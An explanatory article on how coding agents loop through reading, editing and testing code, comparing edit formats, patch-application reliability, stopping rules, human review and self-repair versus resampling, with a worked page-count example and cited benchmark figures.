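# Coding tools that propose, apply and revise changes in a loop, and how reliable their software is

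## What these tools do, step by step

A coding agent is a language model that works over many steps with tools to read files, edit them and run commands. Someone types a request such as "the last page of search results is missing". The agent searches the project for the relevant code, changes a few lines, runs the project's tests and, if a test fails, changes the lines again. Before such tools existed, programmers who used language models had to paste code into a chat window, copy the answer back, run it and paste in the error message themselves. In most current products, the model's output also determines when the agent stops.

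### The parts

A repository is the folder that holds a software project's files and a record of past changes to them. The files include tests. Each test is a short program that runs part of the project on a known input and compares the result with the answer its writer expected. A large project may have thousands of tests, and one command runs them all. The tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

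A diff, or patch, lists the lines to remove from and add to existing files, in a form that a program can apply automatically. A contributor proposes a change to a project by submitting it for review as a pull request. Merging means accepting the pull request and making the change part of the project.

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file or run a program by itself, so other software, called the harness, does that for it. The harness supplies the model's tools, applies its edits and returns the results. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, where a bare model called once is not an agent but becomes one inside a loop with tools and memory. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four requirements: a loop, tools for files and commands, some management of what goes into the model's limited input, and runtime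 guardrails, such as a request for confirmation before a destructive command.

In one-shot generation, the model receives the task and perhaps some files, writes its code in a single answer, and cannot run or revise it. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the mistake stays in. In a loop, the same mistake produces an error message, which becomes part of the model's next input.

### The loop

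In outline, the harness runs something like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
loop:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply requests no tool:    stop
    if reply asks for a file:     result = contents of the file
    if reply proposes a change:   result = apply the change
    if reply asks for checks:     result = output of the tests
    context = context + reply + result
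    if steps or money run out:    stop
```

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups the steps into three phases: gather context, take action, and verify results. The phases blend into one another, and a run may pass through them many times.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the model receives at each pass in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The first input contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. Codex runs the command, adds the request and its output to the end of the text, and sends the whole text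 back to the model. Each input begins with an exact copy of the previous one because Codex doesn't rely on the server to remember earlier calls.

The input therefore grows with every step, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the text approaches the limit, the harness replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the summary, which matters most in long unattended runs.

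Some tools give the model less control over the order of events. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents to see what drives the loop in each. In nine of them, the model's output determines which tools are used and what is explored. In Aider, an older command-line tool, the user picks the files and the model has no tools to call. The model writes an edit, and the harness applies it, runs the tests and a linter (a program that scans code for likely mistakes), and returns any errors for another try, up to a fixed number of rounds. Agentless, another of the 13, is a fixed pipeline of ten stages with no feedback between them. It samples many candidate patches and picks one by majority vote.

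### A worked example

Suppose a website shows ten search results per page. A function in the repository's `pages.py` file calculates the number of pages. In it, `n` is the number of items, `size` is the number per page, and `//` is Python's division operator that discards the remainder.

```python
def page_count(n, size):
    return n // size
```

A function that counts pages returns 2 for 25 items, so the last five items never appear. A user asks an agent to fix it. The repository has two tests for the function, which check that 25 items give 3 pages and that 20 items give 2. At the start, the 25-item test fails and the 20-item test passes.

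On the first call the model has the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's complaint. Its reply asks for `pages.py`, and the harness returns the two lines above. On the second call the model has those lines as well, and its reply contains a diff and a request to run the tests:

```diff
 def page_count(n, size):
-    return n // size
+    return n // size + 1
```

The harness applies the diff, runs the tests and adds their output to the context:

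```
test_25_items   passed
test_20_items   FAILED: expected 2, got 3
```

The third call includes everything so far: the complaint, the original function, the first diff and the failure. The reply is a second diff.

```diff
 def page_count(n, size):
-    return n // size + 1
+    return (n + size - 1) // size
```

Both tests pass. The fourth reply requests no tool. It is a short message that the page count is fixed, and the loop ends.

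| Items, at 10 a page | Original | First diff | Second diff | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second formula works in general because any *n* items make *q* full pages plus a remainder *r*. The right answer is *q* when *r* is zero and *q* + 1 otherwise. The first diff always returns *q* + 1, so it fails exactly when *r* is zero. The second adds *size* − 1 before dividing, which completes another page when *r* is at least one but falls one item short when *r* is zero. The first diff was also a regression, a change that breaks something that worked before, since the original function handled the 20-item case correctly.

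Without the 20-item test, the first diff passes every remaining test. The model has no failure to respond to, so the loop most likely stops at `n // size + 1` and reports success. This is a false acceptance, a wrong patch that passes the check used to decide when the loop stops. The mistake is easy to make because the user complained about a list of 25 items, so 25 is the natural number to test. At ten items a page, the wrong formula fails for only one list length in ten, so a tester who picked a length at random would usually miss it too. A current model would very likely write the correct formula on its first attempt, but in code where the right answer is less familiar, the outcome depends in the same way on which tests exist.

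### When the loop stops

The loop in the pseudocode ends when a reply contains no tool request or when the run reaches a limit on steps or money. Codex and Claude Code both normally end the first way. Anthropic's kit for developers building on Claude Code's loop sets no cap on turns or spending by default. A cap can also end a run too early. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent asked to fix the failing tests in one file runs the tests, reads two files, and only then edits. A cap of two turns would have stopped it before it changed anything.

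Other rules take the decision to stop away from the model that does the work. Aider's harness ends its repair rounds once the checks pass. With the goal command in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the user states a condition in advance. Each time the agent tries to stop, a separate evaluator model checks that condition and makes the agent continue if it isn't met. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds two reasons to end a run that isn't succeeding. One is a fatal error, such as missing credentials. The other is a lack of progress, which a harness can detect when, say, the last three versions of the files are identical.

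*Bounded Loops* (2026) separates five ways a run can end: the check passed, the budget ran out, the run is waiting for approval, someone killed it, or the check could not run. Only the first is evidence of the code's quality, and only for what the check was able to establish. Product labels can obscure this distinction. Anthropic's kit marks a run as a "success" when Claude finishes normally, which means that the model stopped calling tools, whether or not a test ran.

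Agents often keep working after they have produced a correct patch. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the state of the repository after every step of each run and later graded each version with tests hidden from the agent. The tasks came from versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source projects. Among runs that reached a correct patch, the first edit was correct in 38% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. In the main experiments, between 35% and 60% of a typical successful run came after the first correct patch, mostly in further testing and reading. In 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch, later edits broke it and the agent submitted a wrong one.

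The 82% is for the open model Qwen3-Coder on 500 Python tasks, where the first edit typically came at step 30. Most of its successful runs needed no repair, so any contribution the loop made to correctness in those runs came before that edit, while the agent was finding and reading the relevant code. Revision mattered more on the harder tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The 38% is for another open model, Seed-OSS, which went through an average of 3.6 different patches there before one was right. Both figures cover only runs that eventually reached a correct patch, and more than half of Qwen3-Coder's runs on the 500 tasks never did.

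Agents can see only their own tests and not the hidden ones, so stopping at the first passing test can leave faults in a patch. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed recorded runs to estimate the effect of stopping earlier. In a fresh set of 386 runs, stopping once the same patch had passed the agent's tests twice cut costs by 23% and lowered the share of tasks solved by one percentage point, though the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a drop of more than two points. Further work does sometimes fix a patch that passed the agent's tests while still faulty. Agents can also give up too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts it as an error to hand a task back before trying to recover from a fault, and also to persist after the evidence shows that the agent needs outside help.

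### From Aider to Codex

Aider had a small version of the loop in 2023. In its *GPT code editing benchmarks*, the tool gave a model 133 Python exercises, saved each answer to a file and ran the exercise's tests. If any tests failed, the tool sent back the first 50 lines of error output and allowed one more attempt. The model never received the tests' source code. Much of the project's early effort went into the edit format, the notation the model must use to write its changes.

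*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) moved the loop from exercises to whole repositories. It gave GPT-4 Turbo commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and the model resolved 12.47% of 2,294 SWE-bench tasks. The best earlier system, which used Claude 3 Opus and had to write its patch in one go from files picked out by a keyword search, resolved 3.8%. When that system used GPT-4 Turbo instead, it resolved 1.31%.

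On 300 of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% with one-shot generation, 11% in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% in a loop with SWE-agent's purpose-built commands. So the loop and the design of the harness both mattered. The comparison doesn't show how much of the first increase came from running code and how much from looking around the repository. The loop was also expensive, averaging $1.59 per resolved task on the full set, compared with $0.13 for one-shot generation. When a run went over $4, the harness submitted whatever edits existed at that point.

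The large AI companies then released agents of their own. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI launched Codex CLI that April.

### How much code they write now

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. According to the prospectus, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter averaged more than 45 times the 2024 level. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports the same figures from the amended filing of early November.

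Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from below 10% when Claude Code launched to more than 80% by May 2026, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that by August some 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work inside the company.

As Montoro points out, the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution". It could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't specify how much of the generated code is used without a person editing it. The 45-fold figure measures volume, and an agent can easily produce more code than a task needs.

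Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to measure the amount of work instead, using the 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change, and added up the hours for 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates exceeded 24 hours on 8% of their working days, against 2% a year earlier. The 2% is based on about two days out of 101, and the share was 1% or less in the following two quarters, so the rise is clearer from late 2025 onwards. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

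The evidence is thinner outside these two companies. Rombaut uses stars, which users give to bookmark projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, as a rough sign of adoption. The open-source agent OpenCode had 135,000 stars, Codex CLI had 72,000 and Aider had 43,000. A star shows interest, but many people who star a project never run it.

### Who looks at the code

The amount of human supervision in this loop can vary widely. Under the closest supervision, a person approves each diff before the harness applies it. In the page-count example, that person would have seen the line `n // size + 1` before any test ran, and a careful reader might have asked what happens with exactly 20 items.

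In a looser arrangement, the agent edits and tests freely, and a person reviews the final pull request. The reviewer usually sees the finished change without the failed attempts that led to it. If the 20-item test were missing, the reviewer would see a plausible one-line change and a set of passing tests.

The code may also go into use without human review once it passes the automatic checks. Chen and colleagues describe three similar arrangements for AI systems that improve their own work: a person reviews each change, people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use, or the system generates, checks and applies its changes without human review.

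A tool's permission settings control what the agent may do while it runs, but they don't determine whether anyone reviews its code. Claude Code's modes range from asking before most actions to running nearly everything without asking, and Anthropic recommends the least restrictive mode only in isolated environments. A team can let an agent work unsupervised overnight in a sealed container and still read every line of its pull request in the morning. Someone who approves forty diffs in a row without reading them ends up with unreviewed code, meaning code put into use without a person having read and understood it.

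Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a routine that starts every hour, looks for new bug reports, tries three solutions to each in parallel and has another agent review them. No person is present while it runs. The company's prospectus says its own engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. To review all of that work by reading it, each engineer would have to read more than 45 times as much code a day as an engineer contributed in 2024.

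## How a proposed change is written and applied to files

The harness in the page-count example applied both of the model's diffs, but this step can fail even when the model has identified the exact line to change. The model has to describe the change in text, and a small mistake can produce an edit that the harness can't apply or applies to the wrong lines.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes the old code C and the new code C' and returns a description of the change. Patch takes the old code and the description and returns the new code. For any two versions of a file, the functions must satisfy

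```
Patch(C, Diff(C, C')) = C'
```

Rewriting the whole file is a special case in which the description is C' itself and Patch ignores C. The equation rules out formats that lose information, but it doesn't prevent mistakes by the model, because the model writes the description directly, without running Diff or having a finished C' to compare against. The harness then runs Patch on whatever the model wrote.

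### One fix in four formats

The whole-file version of the page-count fix needs no special notation:

```python
def page_count(n, size):
    return (n + size - 1) // size
```

A unified diff, which the version-control program Git prints by default, has a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. The other lines are context.

```diff
--- a/pages.py
+++ b/pages.py
@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
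 def page_count(n, size):
-    return n // size
+    return (n + size - 1) // size
```

The numbers between the `@@` signs locate the change. In both the old file and the new one, this block starts at line 1 and is two lines long.

A search-and-replace block has no numbers. It quotes the old text and then gives the new:

```
pages.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return n // size
=======
    return (n + size - 1) // size
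>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Claude Code's edit tool takes the same two pieces of text as separate fields. Rombaut found that several independently developed agents had converged on this kind of exact string replacement. The block version has a small weakness. If the file contains marker lines, as documentation about the format would, the patch can fail and the equation above no longer holds.

OpenAI's models write a format called V4A for a tool named `apply_patch`:

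```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: pages.py
@@
 def page_count(n, size):
-    return n // size
+    return (n + size - 1) // size
*** End Patch
```

The V4A format is close to a unified diff without line numbers. The harness finds where to apply a change by searching the file for the patch's context and minus lines, and the model can add a function's name after `@@` to narrow the search. One patch can also create, delete and rename files. According to *The V4A Diff Format*, OpenAI trained its models specifically to write this notation.

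For a two-line file, the whole-file version is the shortest of the four. In a 2,000-line file the other three would hardly grow.

### From text to file

Suppose the model has sent the search-and-replace block. The harness first checks that the path lies inside the project. It then reads the current `pages.py` and looks for the anchor, the quoted text that marks where the edit belongs. A typical procedure runs like this:

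```
found = places where the anchor occurs exactly
if found is empty:    found = places where it occurs, ignoring whitespace
if one place:         replace the text there and report success
if no place:          report that the text is missing
if several places:    report that the text is ambiguous
```

An edit can change the wrong code if its anchor matches more than one place. For example, if `pages.py` also had a function `full_pages`, which counts only complete pages and correctly returns `n // size`, the anchor `return n // size` would occur twice. A harness that took the first match could break the correct function and leave the faulty one unchanged. Including the line `def page_count(n, size):` in the anchor would make it unique. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) generated search-and-replace edits from known old and new versions with a program, without using a model. Depending on the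 collection, the edits reproduced the right file only 81% to 94% of the time, because some anchors were ambiguous.

When nothing matches, many harnesses relax the comparison. Ignoring whitespace lets them find the text even if the model dropped a trailing space or wrote tabs instead of spaces. In Python, indentation determines which block a line belongs to, so the harness must also restore the right indentation when it writes the new text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes two, OpenCode and Hermes, that search in nine stages and eventually accept text that is merely similar. If all its searches fail, Google's Gemini CLI sends the edit to a language model for repair.

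In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured the risks of each kind of matching. The study defined the correct result for each of 640 edits to 224 Python files, then changed the files' indentation or added or deleted lines above the target. Some edits failed with an error, while others were applied in the wrong place but reported as successful.

| How the harness locates the edit | Applied correctly after a disturbance | Applied wrongly, with no error |
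|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Text, ignoring whitespace | 57.1% | 0% |
| Similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, using the standard `patch` program | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Edits placed by text matching had no silent errors only when the harness rejected ambiguous anchors. When it took the first match instead, about 2% of those edits landed silently in the wrong place. Similar-text matching was much riskier when one edit had several separate parts, with silent errors in 39% of trials. Althoubi's own method accepts a similar passage only if it scores at least 0.90 for similarity and beats the next candidate by 0.20. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of the disturbed single edits, so the agent has to retry the rest.

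Althoubi disturbed the files on purpose, so the table doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Some drift is normal in an agent's work, though. After the agent adds an import at the top of a file, the line numbers already in its context are off by one for all the code below.

A change that spans several files can also fail partway through. OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, a guide for developers who write their own harness, gives the example of renaming a function from `fib` to `fibonacci` in one file and updating the import in another. If the first edit succeeds and the second fails, the program imports a function that no longer exists. The harness can undo the first edit, which keeps the program working but loses a good edit, or it can keep the first edit and report that the second failed. OpenAI leaves that choice to the developer. Hermes checks all parts of a patch before it writes any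 of them.

The harness then reports the result to the model. If an edit fails, OpenAI recommends returning a "failed" status with a short explanation, such as that the file doesn't exist, so that the model can correct its next attempt. Aider and Hermes also show the closest lines they found, and after three failures Hermes steers the model towards rewriting the whole file. Pi, another agent in *Harness Engineering*, doesn't run any tool call from a reply that hit the length limit, because a truncated edit can look complete. A success message shows only that the text went where the edit specified, not that the code is correct, and the edit with the wrong formula `n // size + 1` applied without error.

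### Why line numbers go wrong

To write a unified diff, a model must give each block's starting line and length before writing the block. This requires it to count lines in a file it received as a stream of text and predict how many lines it will write. A mistake in quoted text usually causes an error because nothing matches, but a wrong line number may go undetected because it still points to some line in the file.

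Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned open models separately on each format, so that no format would be at a disadvantage because it was unfamiliar. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, has about seven billion parameters. They tested it and a larger version on short Python tasks, some with written instructions and some with code to fix that failed its tests. The table gives the average percentage of solutions that passed.

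| Format | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal diff with line numbers | 14.1 | 23.1 |
| The same, with numbered lines in the input | 31.1 | 42.6 |
| Minimal diff with a text anchor | 45.7 | 54.4 |
| Text anchor with at least three lines of context | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Whole file | 57.1 | 63.9 |
| Whole functions | 57.3 | 64.9 |

Numbering the input lines removes the need to count them and roughly doubles the score, but text anchors do much better. For the line-numbered formats, the researchers used a patch tool that applied changes at the given line numbers without the usual check of the surrounding text. Almost every diff applied, but a linter found extensive damage in the resulting code.

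The remaining rows suggest a second difficulty, which is that a minimal diff consists of fragments, while models learned mostly from complete code. Function-level diffs, which replace each affected function as a unit, match whole-file accuracy here. Their 0.2-point advantage on the smaller Qwen model means little, and on a third model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whole files were ahead by 1.4 points. The 14.1% explains why tool builders avoid line numbers, but it is a poor estimate of how a frontier model would do, because these models are small by current standards.

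### Line tags and apply models

Text anchors have a cost of their own, since the model must copy the old text exactly. Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, proposed attaching a short tag to each line, computed from the line's content. When the agent reads `pages.py`, it might receive:

```
1:7c|def page_count(n, size):
2:e4|    return n // size
```

The model can then specify line `2:e4` for replacement without quoting its text. If the line has changed or moved since the model read the file, the tag at that position most likely differs, and the harness rejects the edit. A two-digit hexadecimal tag has only 256 possible values, so about one different line in 256 would pass the check by chance.

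Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used a second model to make the exact edits. The main model writes a sketch of the new code, which may leave out unchanged parts, and an "apply" model merges the sketch into the file. According to Bölük, Cursor fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model for this job and reported that rewriting the full file worked better than Aider-style diffs for files under 400 lines. Merging works even if the sketch is loosely written, but without exact matching, the apply model could change a line elsewhere in the file without causing an error.

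Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Edit*, tested a similar division of labour. GPT-5 ran the agent and described each change in plain language, and the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the edit. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the share of edits without formatting errors rose from 93.4% to 96.1%. The resolve rate, the share of tasks whose final patch passes all the grading tests, rose from 69.9% to 71.3%. The cost rose by 10%, partly because the agent inspected more files before editing. With a second helper model that picked out the relevant parts of each file, the resolve rate reached 72.0% and the total cost was 18% below the original.

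### When a diff costs more than a rewrite

Providers charge for each token, a short chunk of text, and models write their output one token at a time, so a long rewrite is slow and expensive. But diffs also repeat text. A search-and-replace block that changes one line, with three lines of context on each side, contains the seven original lines and their seven-line replacement. Changing *k* separate lines with *c* lines of context on each side takes 2*k*(2*c* + 1) lines. Five such changes take 70 lines, so rewriting a 60-line file in full is cheaper. A unified diff includes the context only once, so the same five changes take 40 lines plus headers.

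A diff for a short file is often no shorter than the file itself. In Cheng and colleagues' main training set, where the original code averaged about 200 tokens, a text-anchored diff was shorter than a full rewrite in only 22% of examples. On 80 longer tasks, output averaged 648 tokens for whole files, 613 for text-anchored diffs and 547 for function-level diffs. The researchers then trained the model to choose between a diff and a full rewrite. With function-level diffs, average output fell to 482 tokens at about the same accuracy as always rewriting the whole file. With text-anchored diffs, it fell to 433 tokens, but the pass rate was 33%, compared with about 40% for whole files.

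Models don't reliably make this choice well without training. GPT-5, given a description of a block-level format and one example, picked the more efficient option 56.5% of the time, compared with 91% for the trained 7B model. The comparison favours the 7B model, because GPT-5 had not been trained on the format.

Liu designed a format in which the model doesn't have to generate unchanged text. The model names a range of lines in the old version, and the software copies them in a single step. In three collections of edits, 74% to 98% of the tokens in the new version were in lines that could be copied this way. For passages of 8 to 512 tokens, copying was 7 to 303 times as fast as generating. However, the format depends on accurate line numbers. When Liu took perfect edits and randomly shifted the ends of each range by at most one line, the share that reproduced the right file fell from 100%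 to 15.5%.

### Which format suits which model

In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) tested how well models write out an edit when they don't have to decide what to change. They gave each model the old and new versions of a file and asked for the difference in a particular format. The 1,000 examples came from real changes in five programming languages. The figures below are the percentage of edits that reproduced the new file exactly, apart from blank lines.

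| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0 | 0 |

Search-and-replace worked best for the larger models. It also helped the 7B model, though that model still failed on most examples, while the tiny GPT-4.1-nano did far better with unified diffs. The researchers suggest that search-and-replace is easier because each replacement is independent and there are no line counts to keep consistent. Familiarity with a format also matters. When the prompt asked GPT-4.1 for a unified diff without describing one, more than half of its answers came in V4A, the format OpenAI had trained it on. All of these models wrote a single answer without extended reasoning, so the scores don't apply directly to a current agent.

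An older and widely repeated result went the other way. In 2023, Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reported that switching from search-and-replace to unified diffs raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 20% to 61% on 89 refactoring tasks. The tasks were meant to provoke the model into writing comments like "add logic here" in place of code. Unified diffs cut the number of tasks with such comments from 12 to 4. Aider told the model to leave out line numbers and still applied each block as a search and replace. The improvement therefore came from how GPT-4 Turbo behaved when it wrote diffs, and was specific to that model.

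### Changing only the edit tool

Bölük's test in February 2026 is the strongest recent evidence that the format matters. Bölük introduced small bugs into files from React, a large JavaScript project, and described each bug in English. Sixteen models attempted 180 tasks, three times each, with three edit tools: OpenAI's patch format, string replacement and the tagged lines. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with the patch format and 68.3% with tagged lines. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens because it no longer wasted them on failed edits.

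Grok Code Fast 1 gained so much mostly because the patch format suited it badly. Only OpenAI had trained its models to write that format, and half of Grok 4's patches failed to apply in the same test. String replacement is the fairer baseline, and tagged lines matched or beat it for most models.

The developer nwyin later repeated this closer comparison in *Hashline vs Replace*, running three models on 20 tasks in each of three languages. The published percentages work out to 143 successes out of 180 with string replacement and 136 with tagged lines. Gemini 3 Flash did much worse with tags in Python, at 70% against 95%, but slightly better in TypeScript. Each task accounts for five percentage points in these per-language results, and nwyin warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. The replication didn't include the patch format, so it didn't test the largest differences Bölük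 found.

Of 20 failed string replacements, about 11 quoted code that wasn't in the file, about 8 had line numbers mixed into the quoted text, and only one failed because of a whitespace error. None of the 134 edits relied on the harness's tolerance for whitespace differences. In 2023, by contrast, turning off Aider's flexible matching increased editing errors ninefold.

### How much the format matters for the newest models

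How edits are written and applied now usually has little effect on the final result when a capable model works in a loop. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven recent models in the harnesses Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent has no edit tool, so models change files with shell commands. Four of the models were also tested on a large set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, where their average success rates in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 95.1% of tasks in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same harness.

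These harnesses also differ in their instructions and in how they manage long conversations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the edit format. Even so, a large benefit from an edit tool could be hidden only if something else cancelled it out. One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, but Liu and Han link that gap to replies that hit the output limit.

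Much of this is because the agent can retry an edit that fails with an error and still complete the task. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a weak 8-billion-parameter editor with GPT-5-mini, the share of edits without formatting errors rose from 68.6% to 96.9%, but the resolve rate rose only from 68.5% to 72.0%. Some of that gain may have come from better code rather than better formatting. The effect of bad formatting is clearer in the main agent's cost, which fell by 22%.

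Between April and July 2026, Mistral's agent, Vibe, dropped its search-and-replace tool in favour of exact string replacement. *Harness Engineering* cites this change as further evidence that stronger models need less tolerance for inexact matches. A footnote in the study weakens the argument, because the old tool had used similar-text matching only to write better error messages, never to apply an edit.

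The format still matters when a model has learned one notation and the harness uses another. OpenCode gives OpenAI's GPT models the patch tool and most other models string replacement. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on recorded runs from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another.

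## Repairing a failed attempt compared with starting again

When an edit applies cleanly but a test then fails, the harness can show the model its failed attempt, usually with the error message, and ask for a correction. This is called self-repair, and it produced the second diff in the page-count example. The harness can instead discard the attempt and send the original request again, which is called resampling. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so a second answer to the same request often differs from the first and may be correct.

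A repair loop can benefit from both the extra attempt and the information in the feedback. Comparing the loop with one-shot generation measures these two effects together. To measure the effect of the feedback alone, researchers have to compare repair with resampling, which starts again from the original prompt, at the same number of attempts.

### What another attempt is worth

If each independent try solves a task with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is

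```
1 - (1 - p)^k
```

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.3, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A tool that goes from 30% on the first attempt to 75% after four repairs therefore does worse than sending the same request five times, even though it looks very good next to one-shot generation. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) gives the rule that a loop using *k* extra samples deserves credit only for what it achieves beyond *k* uninformed ones.

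The formula applies to one task, or to tasks that are all equally hard. Suppose instead that a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 30%, but five tries solve only about 49% of the tasks, because extra tries don't help with the impossible half. Researchers can't calculate the resampling baseline from an average score, so they have to run it.

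Repairing a failed attempt and starting again both require a test for correctness. Five fresh samples may well include a correct program, but without a test the harness cannot reliably identify it. If the test is weak, either method can lead the harness to accept an incorrect program.

### The first comparison at equal budgets

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing failed programs with starting again. Their problems included 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of competition and interview questions. They counted every program the model wrote, whether a first draft or a repair, and allowed the same number of independent samples for starting again.

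Whether repair beat starting again depended on how the loop divided its attempts between first drafts and repairs. When GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts and repaired each one once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent samples. When it wrote two first drafts and attempted ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent samples. Writing more drafts raises the chance that at least one is close enough to fix, while ten repairs of a badly conceived program may all fail.

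GPT-4 was also poor at explaining its own mistakes. The researchers asked 16 people to write explanations for 40 failed programs. When GPT-4 was given these explanations instead of its own, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people.

### Newer models and five attempts

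GPT-4 is long out of date, and later models gain more from repair than it did. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to five attempts at each of a set of short Python exercises, 164 from the HumanEval benchmark and 257 from MBPP. After each failure, the model received its last program and the error message. The table gives the cumulative percentage of exercises solved.

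| Model | HumanEval: first try | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | MBPP: first try | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
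| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Repair raised every model's score, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two repairs produced between 76% and 95% of each gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 17.1-point gain probably overstates its skill at repair. Its first score was low partly because its reasoning text got mixed up with its code and the software sometimes failed to extract the program.

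How often models repaired their code depended heavily on the type of error. On HumanEval, they eventually fixed about 77% of name errors, where the code refers to something that doesn't exist, and about 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of programs that ran and gave the wrong output. A name error's message identifies the missing name, which is often most of the information needed for the fix, whereas a wrong output shows that the logic is faulty but not where. Wrong outputs were also the most common failure on the first attempt, so the most helpful messages applied to a minority of the mistakes.

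The same tests supplied these messages, determined when repair stopped, and produced the final score. The gains therefore show how often a model can pass tests after seeing how it failed them, feedback that an agent graded on hidden tests doesn't get.

Arimbur also ran resampling with four of the models on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of the exercises with five independent samples and 76.8% with repair. Repair did better with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), and the two methods tied at 92.7% with Qwen3 32B. This fits the idea that stronger models make better use of error messages, but each difference is only about four to six exercises. Repair also always took the most likely token, while resampling used a temperature of 0.8, which makes the output more random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

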